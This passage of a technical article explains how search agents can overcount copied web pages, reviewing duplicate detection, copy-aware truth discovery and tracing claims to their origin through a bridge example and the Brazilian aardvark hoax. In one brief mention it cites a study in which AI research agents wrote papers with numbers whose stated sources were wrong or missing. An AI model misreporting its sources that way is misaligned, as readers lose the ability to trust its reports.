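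The near-perfect scores show that Opus and Sol can apply a known formula, but a search agent needs to do more because web pages don't supply the numbers. In another later run, Shao and colleagues withheld the numbers for dependence and garbling and described dependence in words, using four levels. They still gave the models the starting probability and the reliability of each report. Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both matched it in all 998 when they had the numbers.

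That drop is smaller than it sounds, since nobody could calculate an exact answer from a verbal description. Both models gave agreeing reports less weight when the description implied more dependence. At δ = 0.3, for example, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 instead of 1.70, an error that would move a probability of 0.74 to about 0.76. The two models appear to estimate dependence reasonably well when someone tells them roughly how much there is.

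### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the models had already learned. After reading three copies of a report, phi4 accepted 90% of false claims about invented people, but only 24% of claims that contradicted facts it had learned, up from 7% with no report. The same number of copies can therefore have a large effect in a test with invented subjects and a fairly small one in a test about well-known facts. An agent that answers questions about obscure subjects is closer to the test with invented subjects.

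Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the role of prior beliefs directly. Over more than ten million trials with 12 models, they recorded how likely a model was to give each possible answer on its own, then showed it an answer from an outside source such as a calculator or a search tool. In log-odds, their model of the result is

final preference = w × initial preference + weight of the evidence.

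Under Bayes' rule, w (the weight on a model's initial log-odds) is 1, because new evidence adds to earlier evidence without reducing its weight. On arithmetic questions, the measured values of w were between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose that, in the bridge example, a model initially favors 1932 over 1931 by 2.0 in log-odds. If the same values of w applied there, the arrival of a report of 1931 would shrink that preference to between 0.4 and 1.3, before counting the report's own weight.

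This can distort a test for overcounting. If the model has an initial preference, the change in its answer after the first report reflects both the weight of the evidence and the loss of that preference. The first report then looks more powerful than it is, and later copies look weak by comparison. Shao and colleagues' result for GPT-6 Luna, which stayed too close to the starting probability, shows that the distortion can also go the other way. An item on which the model has no initial preference avoids both problems.

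Kawada and Kellis also found that a model was more likely to adopt a wrong answer from outside if it already gave that answer a high probability. If a language model wrote the copied pages, they may contain the same mistakes that a similar model would make, so an agent built on that similar model would be especially likely to accept them. The same evidence could help a weak model and harm a strong one, since a wrong report does more harm when the model would otherwise have been right.

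Models may also check a claim and then fail to act on the result. In logic problems, models that had correctly judged a proposed answer invalid still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they had to answer themselves. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between recognising a source's record and using it.

Metales and colleagues, Naphade, and Schuster and colleagues gave the clearest demonstrations of overcounting in ordinary text, but all used models that have since been superseded, and Schuster and colleagues did not let the models reason before choosing. Newer models produced the best results, but their prompts stated that the sources were dependent. We therefore can't safely assume either that a current agent will count three reprints as independent evidence or that it will recognize them as copies. Prompts and filters can change these results, and Schuster and colleagues reduced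 the effect of repetition by fine-tuning a model, but these approaches work best when something has already identified the copies.

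## Detecting copies by comparing texts

Many copies keep some of the original's words, so the usual way to find them is to measure how much text two pages share. Programs that do this, called near-duplicate detectors, work well on reprints but poorly on rewrites.

### From two pages to a similarity score

A detector first strips boilerplate, the text that a site repeats on many pages, such as menus and cookie notices. It then lists the shingles in what remains, which are all the overlapping runs of five consecutive words. Suppose the newspaper wrote "The bridge opened in June 1931 after two years of work". That sentence has 11 words and therefore seven shingles, from "The bridge opened in June" to "after two years of work".

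The *Jaccard similarity* of two texts is the number of shingles that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the hotel changed "two years" to "three years", four of the seven shingles would change, and the two sentences would share three of 11 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.27. Changing a word affects only the shingles near it, as Leskovec (2025) points out in the lecture slides *Mining Massive Datasets*, so the same edit lowers the similarity less in a longer text. In a 400-word article, it would leave a similarity of 0.98.

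The blogger's rewrite might read "Workers spent two years on the crossing, which welcomed its first walkers in June 1931". It contains the same facts as the newspaper's sentence but shares no shingles with it.

Jaccard similarity also falls when the texts differ in length. If the hotel pasted a 100-word paragraph into a 1,000-word page, the similarity between the two would be only 0.10. An agent should therefore compare the passages around the claim, or divide the number of shared shingles by the number in the shorter text.

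### Finding copies in a large collection

An agent that has read ten pages has 45 pairs to compare, and one that has read 300 has 44,850. A computer can calculate the similarity of every pair exactly at that scale. A builder who wants to find copies throughout a search index needs a faster method. Leskovec calculates that comparing every pair among a million documents would take five days at a million comparisons a second.

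MinHash, the standard shortcut, replaces each document with a short list of numbers called a signature. For each number in the signature, a hash function gives every shingle an arbitrary number, always the same one for the same shingle, and the program keeps the smallest in the document. When two documents are compared, each distinct shingle in them is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The documents' smallest numbers match only if the shingle with the smallest number overall is in both, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity.

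With 64 different hash functions, each document gets 64 numbers, and the share that match between two documents is an estimate of their similarity. At a true similarity of 0.6, the estimate is typically off by about 0.06.

Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing every pair of signatures. The program cuts each signature into bands, for example 16 bands of four numbers, and looks for documents that agree on every number in at least one band. For two documents with similarity *s*, the chance of agreeing throughout a given band is *s*⁴, so the chance that the program finds the pair is

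1 − (1 − *s*⁴)¹⁶.

If two texts have a similarity of 0.6, each band matches with probability 0.13, and at least one of the 16 bands matches with probability 0.89. At a similarity of 0.3, the probability of at least one match is 0.12. Other ways of dividing the same 64 numbers into bands give very different probabilities.

| Similarity | 8 bands of 8 | 16 bands of 4 | 32 bands of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
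| 0.3 | under 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The program then checks these candidate pairs by comparing their full signatures or texts. Checking a bad candidate takes little computing time, but the program never returns to a pair it missed. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of a data-mining textbook, therefore advises using more, shorter bands when it is important to avoid misses. Finally, the program joins matching pairs that have a page in common into chains. If the hotel's page matches both the newspaper's and the tourist board's, all three form one chain.

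### Accuracy on reprints and rewrites

Metales and colleagues used a detector that compares the first 2,000 characters of each article, with 64 hashes and a similarity threshold of 0.6. To test it, they made reprints of 200 articles by removing the dateline and agency credit, dropping the first line and cutting the last 30%. The detector linked 92% of these reprints to their originals.

It linked none of the rewrites mentioned earlier, which phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote under instructions to keep every fact, name and number. The typical rewrite had a similarity of about 0.05 to its original, too low for any reasonable threshold to catch.

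Real reprints can be harder to detect than artificial ones. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, had people group front-page articles from old American newspapers by their original source. Articles from the same source had an average similarity of only 0.23, partly because editors had cut them and partly because scanning had garbled words. The researchers scored each detector on a scale where 0 is what random grouping would achieve and 100 is a perfect match with the human groups. MinHash scored 57.8 on articles from 1930 and 85.7 on those from 1974, which had cleaner scans. Web pages have no scanning errors, so the 1974 score is probably the better guide to how MinHash would perform on them.

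MinHash's score also depends on its settings. It scored 73.7 on both years together, but *RETSim* (2023), a paper about a rival method, reports a score of 78.3 for another version of MinHash on the same collection.

### False links from boilerplate

*Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger, 2006) tested a detector of this kind on 1.6 billion pages. In a sample of the pairs it linked, only 38% were true near-duplicates. The figure was 86% for pages on different sites but 34% for pages on the same site, which often share a template and differ only in the main item. One of the largest sources of error was a database of historic sites in Herefordshire, England, whose pages had 1,000 to 2,000 words each but differed in only about 20. An agent researching an old bridge could easily retrieve such pages and mistake two different bridges for the same one.

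Boilerplate also caused all the false links in the sample of news pairs that Metales and colleagues labelled. When they deleted every line that appeared in at least 20 articles and ran the detector again, the share of real copies rose from 82% to 97%, but the detector missed seven real pairs it had found before.

That rule could also delete the text of a story that 20 newspapers reprinted. Counting how often a line recurs within one site should avoid this. An agent that has read only one page from each site can't count these repeats, so the builder needs to collect other pages from those sites in advance.

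### Why embeddings do not settle the matter

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if their wording differs. Comparing embeddings can therefore match a text with a rewrite of it, but it can also match two reporters' independent accounts of the same event.

Metales and colleagues compared articles by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Depending on the model, the median similarity was 0.89 to 0.98 between an article and its rewrite, and 0.84 to 0.94 between an article and an independent report of the same event. A threshold low enough to catch most rewrites would therefore also link many independent reports.

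Training an embedding model specifically to recognise copies makes it much better at finding them. Silcock and colleagues' trained model scored 91.5 on the old newspapers, while the general-purpose model they started from scored 70.0, lower than MinHash. The trained model still made the same kind of mistake. Of 50 false links that the researchers examined, 48 joined different reports of the same story. In one pair, both reports described a Colorado fire that killed seven people, but in one a miner shouted to wake the family, and in the other he broke in through a window. An agent that merged the two could have lost a separate account of the fire.

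Bara tested the effects of wording and origin separately. A language model wrote four reports on each of 200 fictional companies, either all from one memo or each from its own memo. A program then replaced each report's explanation with stock text, either similar or varied across the four reports, and left the revenue estimates unchanged. A detector grouped the reports by the embeddings of their explanations, and the number of groups was its estimate of the number of origins.

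Varying the stock text raised that number by 1.425 on average. Raising the true number of memos from one to four changed it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The detector merged 62% of the pairs that had separate memos but similar wording, and separated 85% of the pairs that shared a memo but had different wording. No other threshold brought the larger of these two error rates below 85%.

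This is close to a worst case because the stock text contained nothing from the memos, so a detector that read only that text could not find the origins. Bara calls the experiment a deliberately artificial stress test. A real rewrite usually keeps the original's names and figures, which a detector can look for.

### Counting new names and figures

A reporter who gathers evidence separately usually finds new details, such as another witness or a different figure. Metales and colleagues' entity-novelty test uses this to detect copies. A program extracts the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers from two reports of the same event. The novelty score is the share of the later report's items that do not appear in the earlier one. If the score is below 0.4, the test treats the later report as a copy.

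Suppose the newspaper names the engineer, the river and the building firm, and gives the year 1931 and a cost of £4,000. The blogger's rewrite repeats all of these except the cost, and adds the county. One of its five items is new, so its novelty is 0.2 and the test flags it. A historian's article also mentions the river and 1931, but adds the county archive, the mayor and a crowd of 600. Its novelty is 0.6, so it passes as a separate report.

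To evaluate the test, two of the researchers labelled pairs of news articles about the same event without seeing the detector's scores. They agreed that 100 pairs were independent and that 63 were natural derivatives of the same source, such as two journalists' versions of one press release. The researchers compared several methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random copy as more copy-like than a random independent report. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

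| Method | AUC for phi4's rewrites | phi4's rewrites caught at 5% false alarms | AUC for natural derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word overlap | 0.92 | 6% | 0.90 |
| TF-IDF | 0.98 | 64% | 0.80 |
| Five embedding models | 0.87–0.97 | 46–75% | 0.61–0.76 |
| Names and figures | 0.98–0.99 | 91% | 0.61–0.63 |

TF-IDF compares the words two texts use and gives rare words more weight. The false alarms come from a different, program-selected set of pairs, which included some natural derivatives and many reports of different events. This helps explain how five-word overlap can have a high AUC and still catch so few rewrites.

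The entity-novelty test also worked on rewrites by Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99. It wrongly flagged one of the 100 independent pairs. But it recognised only 17% of the natural derivatives, because journalists who rework a press release usually add their own names and figures. Five-word overlap ranked those pairs best, since some journalists keep long passages, but the usual threshold of 0.6 would have missed them all because the researchers had chosen only pairs with a similarity below 0.2.

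The test has other weaknesses. When the researchers told phi4 to add three or four invented details to each rewrite, the share of rewrites the test caught fell from 91% to 74%. The test also can't tell a report that a minister confirmed something from one that the minister denied it, because both contain the same names.

Short texts are a particular problem for agents. A search snippet that says only "The bridge opened in 1931" contains nothing new, so the test would flag it as a copy even if it came from the county archive. On a long page, the test can miss a copy because details such as the hotel's room prices and address would count as new. An agent should therefore run the test on the full passage about the bridge, and give no verdict when the passage has only a few names or figures.

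### Choosing thresholds and joining links

The exact threshold for word overlap matters little in news. Metales and colleagues found that 19.9% of articles had a copy at a threshold of 0.5 and 17.4% at 0.7. The entity-novelty test is more sensitive to its threshold.

| Novelty below | phi4's rewrites caught | Rewrites with invented details caught | Natural derivatives caught | Independent reports flagged |
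|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 15% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 47% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 91% | 74% | 17% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 86% | 30% | 5% |

Ten independent reports form 45 pairs. If the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 5% per pair would give a 90% chance of at least one false link, compared with 36% at a rate of 1%. The lower rate is therefore safer for an agent that compares every pair of results.

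One false link can merge two whole chains. Silcock and colleagues reduced this risk with community detection, which splits groups held together by only a few links. When they instead joined every linked pair, MinHash's score fell from 73.7 to 67.7. On ten million articles, MinHash found an average of 11.55 copies per story even with community detection, while the trained embedding model found 6.41, close to the 6.3 in the hand-labelled data. For a handful of pages, a simpler safeguard is to require every page in a chain to match the earliest one directly. In the longer chains found by Metales and colleagues, 98% of the articles already did, so this rule would have changed those chains little.

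Such a strict rule may miss rewrites, though, because a rewrite that doesn't match the original may match another rewrite. Metales and colleagues had phi4 rewrite each of 20 articles ten times and let each new version match any version already in the chain. The entity-novelty test missed 6% of the rewrites, all of them from three articles.

A builder can run word overlap first, because most of its false links come from boilerplate, much of which a program can remove. The entity-novelty test can then check the remaining pages that report the same event. General-purpose embeddings are useful for finding those pages but not for deciding which are copies.

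Even after both checks, finding no link may be only weak evidence that two pages are independent. In the earlier example, half of all pairs consist of an original and its copy, and two pages agree on 1931. Before any check, the justified confidence in that year is 0.75. The table shows how much this confidence should rise when a detector finds no link, using the detection rates above and assuming that natural derivatives copy the year exactly.

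| Kind of copying | Detector | Chance that an unlinked pair is a copy | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly edited reprints | Word overlap | 12% | 0.83 |
| Rewrites by a language model | Word overlap | 63% | 0.75 |
| Rewrites by a language model | Entity novelty | 14% | 0.83 |
| Natural derivatives | Entity novelty | 59% | 0.76 |

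## Inferring copying from shared mistakes

Someone who rewords a page removes the phrases it shares with the original but usually keeps the claims, including any false ones. If the newspaper named the wrong building firm for the bridge, and the hotel's page names the same wrong firm, the hotel probably copied the newspaper, even if the two pages share no phrases. If both name the right firm, they may have found it separately. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sources often agree on the true answer but seldom on the same false one.

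Editors of ancient texts have long used this reasoning to work out how hand-copied manuscripts are related. Two manuscripts may share a correct reading simply because both descend from the author's original. If they share a distinctive error, they probably descend from a later copy in which a scribe made that error. Editors give little weight to errors that scribes could easily make independently, such as skipping a line when two lines end with the same word. Berti-Equille and colleagues compare the method to teachers looking for identical wrong answers in a multiple-choice quiz.

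### How strongly each agreement suggests copying

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this idea into a probability model. In truth discovery, a source is a website or database that gives values for many items, such as the authors of many books. The model compares two sources item by item, using three numbers:

- ε, the error rate, is the probability that a value is false if the source found it independently.
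- n is the number of possible false values for each item, all equally likely.
- c is the probability that a copier copied any given value instead of finding it independently.

Suppose ε is 0.2, n is 10 and c is 0.8. Two independent sources both give the true value with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each gives any particular false value with probability 0.02, so both give that value with probability 0.0004. There are ten false values, so the sources agree on a false value with probability 0.004. They disagree with probability 0.356.

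If one source copies from the other, it takes the other's value 80% of the time, whether that value is true or false. The rest of the time, the two behave like independent sources.

| The two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | (1 − ε)² = 0.64 | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | ε²/n = 0.004 | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n = 0.161 | 40.2 |
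| Different values | 0.356 | (1 − c) × 0.356 = 0.071 | 0.2 |

The last column gives likelihood ratios, like those used earlier to weigh reports, but for the odds that one source copies the other. The model treats items as independent, so their ratios multiply. If one in five pairs of sources involves copying, the odds start at 0.25 to 1. A single shared falsehood raises them to about 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91. About 20 shared truths would have the same effect, and one disagreement cancels about nine shared truths.

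The two ratios for agreement come from one formula. If an independent source would give a value with probability p, two sources that agree on it raise the odds of copying by a factor of

(1 − c) + c/p.

The probability p that an independent source gives a particular value is 0.8 for the true value and 0.02 for each false one. The lower p is, the more strongly a shared value suggests copying. If there were only two possible false values, p would be 0.1 for each, and a shared false value would favor copying by only 8.2 to 1.

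### Estimating truth and copying together

To use these ratios, a program needs to identify which shared values are false, but that depends on which sources copied. Dong and colleagues solve this by estimating the false values and the copying in turn, each from the other, until the estimates stop changing.

Their example is a variant of the employer table described earlier.

| Source | Stonebraker | DeWitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
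|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all true) | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| B | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| C | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| D (copied C) | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| E (copied C with one mistake) | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A plain vote follows C and its copiers, and gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong.

In the first round, the program has no information about which values are true, so it bases the probability of copying on how many values each pair of sources shares. That probability is 0.99 for every pair among C, D and E, and 0.87 for A and B, which share three values.

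The program then counts the first source for each value as one vote, and each later source as a fraction of a vote equal to the probability that it found the value independently of the sources already counted. That probability is the product of 1 − cq over the earlier sources, where q is the probability of copying between the later source and each earlier one. With c at 0.8, the three votes for Halevy's employer being UW add up to about 1 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 1.25. Google's two votes add up to 1 + 0.30 = 1.30, so the program chooses Google. Its answer for DeWitt's employer changes to MSR, which is correct, for the same reason.

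These answers improve the estimates of copying in the second round. A and B now appear to share only truths, so the probability of copying between them falls to 0.18. C, D and E share two or three apparent falsehoods, and the probabilities of copying among them stay at 0.97 or above. Google's total rises to 1.85 votes, and the results stop changing, with four of the five employers right. Carey's employer is still wrong because BEA has 1.25 votes, while UCI and AT&T have one each.

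The fuller version of the method also estimates each source's accuracy, A, as the average probability that its values are true. Before any discount for copying, a source's vote has a weight of log[nA/(1 − A)]. In the first round, sources A and C have similar estimated accuracies of 0.52 and 0.53. By the fourth, source A has risen to 0.79 and source C has fallen to 0.48, which is enough for UCI to overtake BEA. After 11 rounds, the estimates for the five sources are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, close to the true shares of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

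Estimating accuracy without checking for copying would make matters worse, because C and D would win most of the votes and so seem the most accurate. The program must also account for copying from the first round onward. If it started with a plain vote, the copied values would win and be treated as true, so C, D and E would appear to share no mistakes.

### Results on booksellers

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookshops. The method had to find each book's complete list of authors in the right order. The researchers checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

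| Method | Share of books correct |
|---|---|
| Plain voting | 0.71 |
| Voting in which similar lists support one another | 0.74 |
| Weighting sources by accuracy | 0.79 |
| Discounting copies | 0.83 |
| Accuracy and copying | 0.87 |
| Accuracy, copying and similarity | 0.89 |

Discounting copies helped more than any other single change. A sample of 100 is too small to conclude much from the gap between 0.87 and 0.89, but a further comparison supports the larger differences. Plain voting and the method that accounts for accuracy and copying disagreed on 143 books. The latter was right on 119 and plain voting on 15.

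Being copied did not indicate that a bookshop was accurate. The program identified ten bookshops that had each probably been copied by more than ten others, and a vote among those ten alone got only 58% of the books right.

The test measured whether the author lists were right, not whether the program had identified the real copiers, since nobody knew which shops those were. Some of the supposed copying may have been a shared habit of leaving out authors. Most errors in the plain vote were missing authors, and two shops that list only a book's first author will give the same wrong list without copying each other.

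The researchers also simulated sources that tried to plant a false value among 25 others. When these sources copied everything from one source, even 1,000 of them could not change any answer. When they copied only half their values and filled in the rest at random, six were enough to change one. Four were enough when they copied 80% of the values from a source that was accurate about everything else, though changing five answers this way took more than 700. A propaganda network could therefore get an occasional false story past this method by mixing it with plenty of accurate news.

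### Who copied whom, and when

The basic model estimates whether two sources are dependent but not which one copied. To estimate that, a program can compare each source's accuracy on the items they agree about with its accuracy on everything else. If the claims about local history that the hotel and the newspaper share are nearly always right, but the hotel's other historical claims are often wrong, the hotel is probably the copier.

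In *Data Fusion*, a later account of the method, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava build this into the likelihoods. The probability that a copied value is true equals the accuracy of the source it was copied from. In their example, sources with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.6 share three true values and disagree on two. The probability that the sources are independent is 0.92. If one did copy, the figures imply that the less accurate source is about three times as likely to be the copier.

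When facts change, the timing of each source's updates gives more clues about copying. Comparing two sites on a single day may be misleading, because a copier that updates rarely will differ from its original, as Berti-Equille and colleagues point out. A slow but independent site can also look like a copier because it always reports changes after the others. *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses each source's update history instead. Its hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of observations, estimates whether and when one source is copying another. This works for information that goes out of date, such as restaurant listings, but not for fixed facts, such as a bridge's opening year.

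Copying can also be indirect. If the blog copied the hotel and the hotel copied the newspaper, the blog and the newspaper will share mistakes although neither copied the other directly. Two pages that both copied the newspaper will share them too. *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (Dong, Berti-Equille et al., 2010) analyzes all the sources together to separate direct copying from these other cases. An agent that only counts origins can often ignore the distinction, since all three pages have one origin either way, but it needs the distinction to find the original.

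Comparing every pair of sources on every item in every round is slow for large collections. Li, Dong and colleagues describe a faster method in *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015). Their program lists each value that at least two sources give, with the sources that give it, and starts with the values whose repetition is the strongest evidence of copying. It skips pairs that share no values, or only a few that are probably true, and stops examining a pair once the evidence is decisive. In later rounds it updates only what has changed. For 3,182 bookshops and 147,431 items, the original method took 11,536 seconds, more than three hours. The list of shared values cut this to 48 seconds, and the other shortcuts cut it to 8. An agent comparing ten pages doesn't need these shortcuts, but they make it practical to check a whole search index in advance.

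### Agreement without copying

Sources can share mistakes even if none of them copied. *Towards Veracity Challenge in Big Data*, a tutorial by Gao, Li and colleagues, describes work by Pochampally and colleagues (2014) on such correlations. For example, two databases may make the same errors because they use the same rules to extract facts from web pages. Sources can also be negatively correlated, as when they cover different subjects. The 2014 method compares how often all the sources in a group are right at once with how often that would happen if they were independent, so it doesn't need to assume copying.

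Popular misconceptions are the most common case on the web. Suppose that 90% of sources that are wrong about a fact give the same wrong answer. An independent source then gives that answer with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the formula above puts the evidence for copying at 4.6 to 1. A model with ten equally likely false answers would put it at 40 to 1 and wrongly classify many independent sources as copiers.

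Dong and colleagues offer two corrections. One replaces the assumption that errors are equally likely with an estimate of how often sources that are wrong give the same answer. The other accounts for the probability that a shared value is true. A widespread falsehood has a fairly high estimated probability of being true, so sharing it counts as weaker evidence of copying. This also applies when the falsehood is widespread because sites copied it, which makes that copying harder to detect.

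Text written by language models creates a similar problem. In Kim and colleagues' exam tests, different models shared one another's mistakes about 60% of the time. If web pages written by different models did so as often, a shared falsehood would favor copying by about 7 to 1 instead of 40 to 1. A builder who uses the model on such pages should lower the ratio accordingly.

Two pages that repeat one misconception share a cause of error even if neither copied the other, so the program should discount their agreement on that point. Mistaking them for copies does harm when the program applies the same discount to everything else they agree on, including facts that each page's writer checked separately.

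### From tables to web pages

Bookshop listings already have labelled fields, but an agent reads prose. It first has to recognise that "opened in June 1931" and "celebrated its ninetieth birthday in 2021" give the same value for the same item, and that "the 1930s" does not contradict 1931. A language model can do this, but if it misreads two pages in the same way, it creates a shared falsehood that neither page contains. The program will then count the reading error as strong evidence of copying. Bara's experiment, in which repeated readings by one model shared most of their errors, suggests that this could happen often. Someone should therefore check any shared mistake against the original text before the agent relies on it.

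Pages also share few claims. In the two collections of bookshop data that Li and colleagues used, about 96% of pairs of shops shared no items. Two pages about a bridge might both give its year, length, width, cost and builder, but many pages will give only the year.

With so few claims, the method can fail on the question the agent is trying to answer. Suppose the agent has only five pages that give 1931 and the opening-day programme, which gives 1932, with nothing else to compare. It doesn't know which year is right, so it must allow for both. Using the numbers from the worked example, agreement between two pages on a value that may be true or false multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.44. If the probability of copying starts at 0.2 for each pair of pages, it rises to just 0.27. After the discount, the five pages still have 3.3 votes to the programme's one. The method therefore accepts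 1931 as true, which makes copying seem less likely, and in the next round the pages have 3.5 votes.

More claims would help, especially if the agent can check some of them elsewhere. Suppose two pages agree on all five details about the bridge. If the agent can't check any of them, the probability of copying is 0.61. If the county archive confirms four and shows that the builder's name is wrong, the probability rises to 0.95. If the archive confirms all five, the probability falls to 0.38. An agent that suspects copying should therefore look up an unusual detail in a reliable record, which can be more informative than finding several more points of agreement.

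A builder can also compare whole sites in advance, using hundreds of claims instead of the five on one page. If the hotel's site shares a dozen rare mistakes with the newspaper's, the agent has good reason to suspect copying when both give 1931. It still can't be sure that date was copied, since a site's writers may copy some pages and research others.

Known relationships between sites can make up for some of the missing evidence. *Influence-Aware Truth Discovery* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2016) treats one source as influenced by another only if a known link connects them and both make the same false claim. On social media, the link might be one user following the other. The method then bases the claim's trustworthiness on both sources. However, it still counts the influenced claim separately, so a builder who wanted to avoid overcounting would also have to give that claim less weight.

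### Truth discovery with language models

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) addresses part of this problem by turning web prose into comparable claims. To judge a page, a language model writes a draft summary from the other pages and splits it into single claims. It then labels each page as supporting, contradicting or not mentioning each claim. A page scores well if its labels match the other pages' labels more often on the same claim than on unrelated claims. The system drops low-scoring pages and writes the summary again.

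Subtracting the matches on unrelated claims penalises a page that supports everything, but it doesn't penalise copying. The paper's guarantees assume that the pages' positions on a claim are independent, given whether the claim is true. Five copies violate that assumption and raise one another's scores, so the filter could keep them and drop the one page that contradicts them. A builder who replaced the scoring with a model of copying could still use the step that extracts claims.

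A language model can also choose between conflicting values itself. In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of sources and the values they reported for books, films and flights. Even GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, did better than four standard methods on all three datasets. It helped that the models could recognise "J.R.R. Tolkien" and "John Ronald Reuel Tolkien" as one author, and they may have memorised some of the answers in training. Neither the prompts nor the four standard methods accounted for copying, so the result doesn't show that a model can replace the method of Dong and colleagues where copying is common.

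*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026), by one of that method's inventors, applies truth discovery to the answers of 13 AI agents built on five base models. Agents with the same base model tend to make the same mistakes, much as copiers do. On 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a plain vote got 62.4% right. The 2009 method scored lower, at 57.0% with the discount for copying and 53.0% when it also estimated accuracy, although neither drop was statistically significant.

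The largest group, six agents built on a small Llama model, was also the least accurate. When such a group dominates the vote, the program treats its answers as correct. It then finds no shared mistakes among the group's members and doesn't discount them, as happened with the five pages about the bridge. Berti-Equille confirmed this by adding artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answers to a set of science questions. Once these agents were the majority, accuracy was about 46% with a discount based on shared mistakes and about 86% with one based on each agent's base model.

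On MMLU, dividing each agent's vote by the number of agents with the same base model raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6%. This weighting required only a record of which base model produced each answer, not an estimate of which answers were true. For web pages, the equivalent would be a record of each page's origin.

Even a correct record doesn't guarantee a better answer. Berti-Equille repeated the MMLU test with hundreds of smaller groups of agents. Discounting the largest bloc of agents that shared a base model beat a plain vote in 98% of randomly chosen groups when that bloc was less accurate than the rest. When the bloc was the most accurate, discounting it did worse than a plain vote in 84% of groups, because this took votes away from the agents most likely to be right. Neither of the two statistics tested could reliably distinguish these cases without known answers.

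Using 20 labelled MMLU questions to choose the single best agent gave an accuracy of 80.5%, higher than any way of combining the votes. Discounting votes by base model gave 71.1%. Someone building a search agent could similarly check a small sample of claims from the sites the agent often uses. The sample would show which sites are accurate, and any rare mistakes in it would help reveal which sites copy.

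## Tracing a claim back to its first source

The methods described so far compare texts that the agent already has. An agent with a search tool can also open the source a page cites, check what that source relies on, and continue until it reaches someone who observed the fact. If each citation can be followed, the agent finds the origin itself, whereas similar wording and shared mistakes are only evidence of a common origin.

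### The procedure

1. State the claim exactly. "The bridge opened to the public in 1931" is a different claim from "workers finished the bridge in 1931".
2. On each page, look for the basis of the claim, such as a footnote, a link, a credit line or the words "according to". If there is none, record that.
3. Open the source that the page names.
4. Check that this source makes the same claim.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each new source until the trail reaches an observation or a dead end. An observation could be a witness's memory, a measurement or a document from the time.
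6. Compare the dates along the trail. Each source should be older than the page that relies on it.
7. Group the pages that lead to the same origin, and list separately those that lead to a dead end.

Step 4 requires checking what a number refers to as well as finding it on the page. A page about the bridge could contain "1931" because the council approved the plans that year. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested automatic checks on numbers in papers written by AI research agents. A check that only looked for the number in the source accepted 87% to 95% of the claims whose stated source was wrong or missing. Also comparing the surrounding context raised the share of accepted claims that were traceable from 77% to 92%, but this stricter check accepted only 60% of the traceable claims.

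For the five pages about the bridge, the agent's record might look like this:

| Page | Stated basis | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Interview with the engineer | The engineer's memory |
| Travel blog | Thanks the newspaper | The engineer's memory |
| Online encyclopedia | Cites the tourist board | Dead end at the tourist board |
| Tourist board | None | Dead end |
| Hotel | None | Dead end |

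Tracing alone doesn't show where three of the five pages got the claim. Comparing the texts explains most of the remaining cases, because the hotel pasted the newspaper's paragraph and the tourist board shortened it. Once the agent has linked the board to the newspaper, it can trace the encyclopedia's claim to the engineer too.

The agent should keep this record in a file, because details can drop out of a long context. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves each relevant fact with its source paper and whether the fact supports the claim. The paper compares it with an agent that used the same model and search tools but kept everything in its context. The agent with the file agreed with expert databases more often on four of five sets of claims and slightly less often on the fifth.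 The largest gap was in nuclear physics, at 52% against 18%. To trace claims, a builder would have to add a field for where each paper got the fact.

### The "Brazilian aardvark"

In July 2008 a 17-year-old student in New York edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a member of the raccoon family, to say the animal was also known as a Brazilian aardvark. He had invented the name as a joke. *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014) quotes the New Yorker article by Eric Randall that exposed the joke.

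An agent that checked the name in early 2014 would have found plenty of support.

| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Before July 2008 | Google finds no use of the name |
| July 2008 | The name appears in Wikipedia's article without a source |
| About a year later | Hundreds of websites about coatis use it |
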